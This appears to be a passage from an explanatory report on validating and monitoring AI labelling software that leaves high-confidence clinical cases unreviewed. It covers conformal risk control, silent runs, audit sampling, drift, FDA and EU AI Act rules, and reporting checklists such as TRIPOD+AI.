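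A hospital that tests thresholds in a fixed order does not need to correct for the number of thresholds. Suppose 0.90 is the first threshold on the list whose true error rate is above the limit. The hospital can choose a threshold with too high an error rate only if 0.90 passes its test, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

The result is a selective-risk guarantee, which combines an error limit with a level of confidence. Here the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 2 per cent of the unread labels are wrong. Kompa and colleagues describe methods in which developers specify both numbers when they train the model.

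### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible labels instead of one. If a hospital asks for 95 per cent coverage, the set will include the true label for at least 95 per cent of future cases on average. (This use of "coverage" differs from the share of cases left unreviewed.)

Software builds the sets by computing a nonconformity score for each past case, for example one minus the probability the model gave the true label. With 999 past cases, it sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest. If that score is 0.85, the set for each new case contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. Report A from the opening example, with probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, gets only the label "no follow-up", so no clinician reviews it. Report B, with 0.490, 0.363 and 0.147, gets both "no follow-up" and "routine follow-up", so it goes to a clinician. Kompa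 and colleagues note that the method works even with uncalibrated probabilities. It can also return an empty set when no label is probable enough, and those cases need review too.

The 95 per cent guarantee applies to all cases together, not to the unread ones alone. Among 1,000 reports, about 50 prediction sets could leave out the true label. If the 500 reports with single-label sets go unread and all 50 misses are among them, the error rate in the unread reports is 10 per cent, twice what a hospital might expect from the guarantee.

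The guarantee also doesn't hold for each patient. An average of 95 per cent across 1,000 patients could combine 96 per cent for 900 of them with 86 per cent for the other 100. Kompa and colleagues compare this to telling a patient the average five-year survival rate for a cancer instead of a rate based on that patient's own features. No method can guarantee a rate for every individual without further assumptions, but a hospital can calibrate separately for each patient group it specifies.

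Conformal risk control extends the idea to other losses, such as errors that nobody reviews. It picks the loosest threshold at which

(errors left unread + 1) / (past cases + 1) ≤ chosen limit.

With the 2,000 cases above and a limit of 1 per cent of all cases, the threshold of 0.95 passes at 17 / 2,001, or 0.85 per cent, and the threshold of 0.90 fails at 28 / 2,001, or 1.4 per cent. This rule limits errors as a share of all cases, so the error rate among unread cases will be higher. It also limits the average share over many hospitals that follow the same procedure. Any one hospital could be above the limit more than 5 per cent of the time, so a hospital that wants assurance about its own error rate should use the upper bound.

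All these guarantees require future cases to resemble past ones. Kompa and colleagues warn that conformal methods are not generally robust to distribution shift, although one extension covers changes in the mix of inputs if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A guarantee computed before a hospital bought a new scanner may not apply to that scanner's images.

### The silent run

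In a silent run, the software processes live cases and records which ones it would leave unreviewed, while clinicians review every case as usual. This can reveal problems that don't show up in stored data, such as images that arrive late or a report template that wasn't in use when the hospital collected its test cases.

The length of the run matters as well as the number of cases. In the 1,000-report example, the high-confidence band would supply 3,000 cases in less than five days, but these might not include any from a weekend shift, a mobile scanner or a winter flu season. If clinicians do not normally check every case, they can review a random sample of those the software would leave unread.

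In the chest X-ray trial by Storey and colleagues, the miss rate among images the software classed as normal was 0.25 per cent, with an upper bound of 0.34 per cent. A hospital with a limit of 0.5 per cent could go on to the next step. One with a limit of 0.3 per cent should stop or collect more cases, because the upper bound is above its limit even though the observed rate is below it.

Radiologists' reports can be wrong too, so a panel should recheck any that disagree with the model and a random sample of the rest. Some diagnoses take years to confirm. The British mammogram data used to test CoDoC included cancers confirmed within 39 months, so a silent run of a few weeks would miss most cancers that appear between screening rounds.

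### Comparison with current practice

A silent run cannot show how clinicians will behave once the software removes cases, because it does not change their work. They may read the remaining cases more carefully, or treat a withheld prediction as a hint. A prospective comparison tests the software and the clinicians' response to it together, by assigning some cases to confidence-based review and others to current practice.

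Randomly assigning single cases is efficient, but clinicians would switch between the two methods all day, and habits from one could affect the other. Assigning whole weeks or sites avoids this but requires more cases. To protect patients, a clinician who does not know the model's answer can read the "unread" cases a few days later and count what the software missed. That delay would be too long for an urgent condition such as a collapsed lung.

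The hospital has to decide before the trial how much worse the new method can be and still be acceptable. Suppose current practice leaves errors in 3 per cent of reports, and the hospital would accept up to one percentage point more. If the two methods are equally good, a trial needs about 3,600 reports in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new method is within that limit. Under the same assumptions, a screening programme that finds eight cancers per 1,000 women and would accept missing no more than one of those eight would need about 98,000 women in each arm.

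A single hospital cannot run a trial of that size alone, so it would have to join one and then use its own silent run to check whether the results apply locally. Paired studies such as the one in Córdoba need fewer patients, but they do not test what happens when cases actually go unread.

### Missing outcomes and the audit sample

After launch, most of the hospital's newly labeled cases are the low-confidence ones that clinicians review. Recalibrating the confidence scores on those cases alone gives misleading results for high-confidence cases.

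In the three-band example, the 100 low-band reports have a mean confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60. Lowering the log-odds by 0.21 corrects that band. If the software applies the same shift to every report, it predicts 46 errors among the 900 unread ones, but there are actually 61. The reviewed cases don't show how overconfident the model is in the middle band.

Counting unreviewed labels as correct would be worse, because the records would show no errors at high confidence and recalibration would raise those scores further. Relying on complaints or return visits would also miss many errors, because a patient whose missed finding gets worse may go to another hospital, and many wrong labels never cause a visible problem.

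An audit sample corrects this if the hospital picks unread cases at random and weights them correctly. Suppose it adds 20 random audits a day to the 100 reviews. Over 30 days, clinicians find 1,200 errors in 3,000 low-band reports and about 41 errors in 600 audited ones. Pooling the two gives an error rate of 34 per cent, which is far too high because the low band is overrepresented. But each audited report represents 45 unread ones, so the 41 errors represent about 1,845. Adding the 1,200 gives about 3,045 errors in 30,000 reports, or 10 per cent, which is the true rate. The software should use the same weights when it recalibrates the scores.

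Audits use reviews that could have found more errors elsewhere. If the 20 audit reviews came out of the existing budget of 100, clinicians would catch about eight fewer errors a day in the low-confidence band and find only one or two in the audit. A hospital can reduce this loss by auditing some confidence bands more heavily than others, provided it records the sampling rates. Auditors should give their own answer before they see the model's.

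### Drift and recalibration

An AI device's performance can change even when its software stays the same. 24x7's *FDA Seeks Public Comment on Real-World AI Medical Device Performance* lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and user behaviour among the causes the FDA has identified.

The hospital can get its fastest warning signs without reference answers by tracking the daily number of cases below the threshold, the spread of confidence scores, the share of each label and the number of missing inputs. If 100 of 1,000 reports normally fall below the threshold, chance alone will rarely move the count by more than about 20. The rise to 160 in the earlier example, after a new report template, would be obvious on the first day. But a model can become less accurate while its scores stay the same, and the hospital can detect that only through the audit sample.

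Audits are slower to detect a rise in errors. Suppose the residual error rate at launch is 1 per cent and the hospital audits 600 unread cases a month, so it expects to find six errors. If the alarm is set at 11 errors, it would go off in about 4 per cent of months even when the rate hasn't changed. If the true rate doubled to 2 per cent, the alarm would go off in about 65 per cent of months, so the hospital might need two or three months to notice. If that delay is unacceptable, the hospital has to audit more cases or leave fewer unread.

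Some changes call for a new check at once:

| Change | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Model version, reasoning settings or supplier | Run stored cases with known answers through the old and new versions, then recalibrate |
| Prompt or list of permitted answers | The same, even if most labels stay the same, because the probabilities may move |
| Scanner, image processing or report template | Review every case from the new source until there are enough to test the threshold |
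| New clinic, patient population or disease rate | Collect known cases from the new group and check calibration separately |

A hospital can easily test a new model or prompt on stored cases, but it cannot use them to measure how the model will perform on images from a scanner acquired later. After any recalibration, the hospital should test its threshold again on cases it did not use to fit the correction. Until then, clinicians should review the affected cases.

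Hospitals may not know when an outside supplier changes the model behind a product, which makes these changes harder to catch. Purchase contracts should guarantee notice before an update and the right to stay on the old version while the hospital tests the new one. Running a small set of stored cases every night would reveal an unannounced change.

### What regulators require in the United States

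Radiological triage software cleared under the existing US rule leaves every case in the reading queue, so its clearance is not evidence that cases can safely go unread.

FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19 under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The paper sets no expectations for evidence, and the agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

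The options it discusses resemble the sequence above. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists tests on past patient data, "shadow deployment" (a silent run), judgement by clinicians and prospective studies, which may not be necessary for every device. After launch, manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests, monitor for drift and have clinicians review sampled outputs. Covington adds that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the general-purpose model inside it.

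*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) grades risk by the harm an incorrect output could do and by how independently the software acts, with four levels of activity ranging from non-directive information to full autonomy. Labels that no one reviews seem to belong near the autonomous end, and the same model's low-confidence labels, which a clinician checks, seem to belong lower. One product could therefore need two kinds of evidence. Digital Health Insights quotes a passage in which the agency distinguishes the performance of a "human-AI team" from that of a device working alone.

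The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has raised this idea before but has been reluctant to act on it. For unreviewed cases, the approach makes sense only if the monitoring includes random audits, because users cannot report errors they never see.

The agency is still seeking advice on endpoints and sample sizes, so the figures of 300 and 3,000 come from statistics and are not a legal standard. It also doubts that the usual approach of testing a representative sample suits generative devices, because the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). A hospital can reduce this problem by restricting the model to a short list of answers, although the inputs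 will still vary.

### What regulators require in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for medical devices do not apply yet. AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it (International Bar Association, *AI based medical devices*). Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves fall outside this category, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

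Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to monitor them and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to check every output, so a hospital could probably leave some cases unread and still comply. But it would need a way to detect failures, and an audit sample would be good evidence that it has one.

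These duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to August 2, 2028. Products already on the market by then will come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Organisations must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The EU's existing medical device rules also still require manufacturers to supply clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale.

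The arrangement may change again. During the negotiations, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to a proposal to move medical devices to another part of the Act, where they would have kept the high-risk label without meaningful high-risk obligations. The final text moved only machinery. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a separate European Commission proposal to make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the European Parliament would vote in December on simplifying those rules.

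### Reporting standards and published studies

TRIPOD+AI (2024) and TRIPOD-LLM (2025) are checklists of what researchers should disclose. Journals can require them for publication, but they are not laws. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Its 27 items include how the researchers chose their sample size, which measures of discrimination and calibration they used, and how the model performed in key subgroups. TRIPOD-LLM adapts the checklist to language models and adds items on topics such as human oversight.

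Neither checklist sets a minimum level of performance, so a study can report every item and still describe an unsafe model. The checklists do help a hospital assess a supplier's evidence, because they make a missing calibration result or an unexplained sample size easy to spot.

Studies of medical AI have often omitted calibration results. Kompa and colleagues noted in 2021 that calibration was not reported for four of the most cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016, and that none of the four had a way to abstain. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. About 95 per cent measured accuracy, but only 1.2 per cent, about six studies, measured calibration or uncertainty. Only 5 per cent used data from real patient care.

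A newer review, *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026), covers 78 studies found in searches up to April 2026. Its summary of study characteristics does not count how many studies assessed calibration, so it cannot show whether that figure has improved. Few of the studies reached the later steps of the sequence. Sixteen had a prospective or controlled design, but only nine tested a model in real clinical work. Forty-four specified human oversight, and nine described monitoring after deployment.
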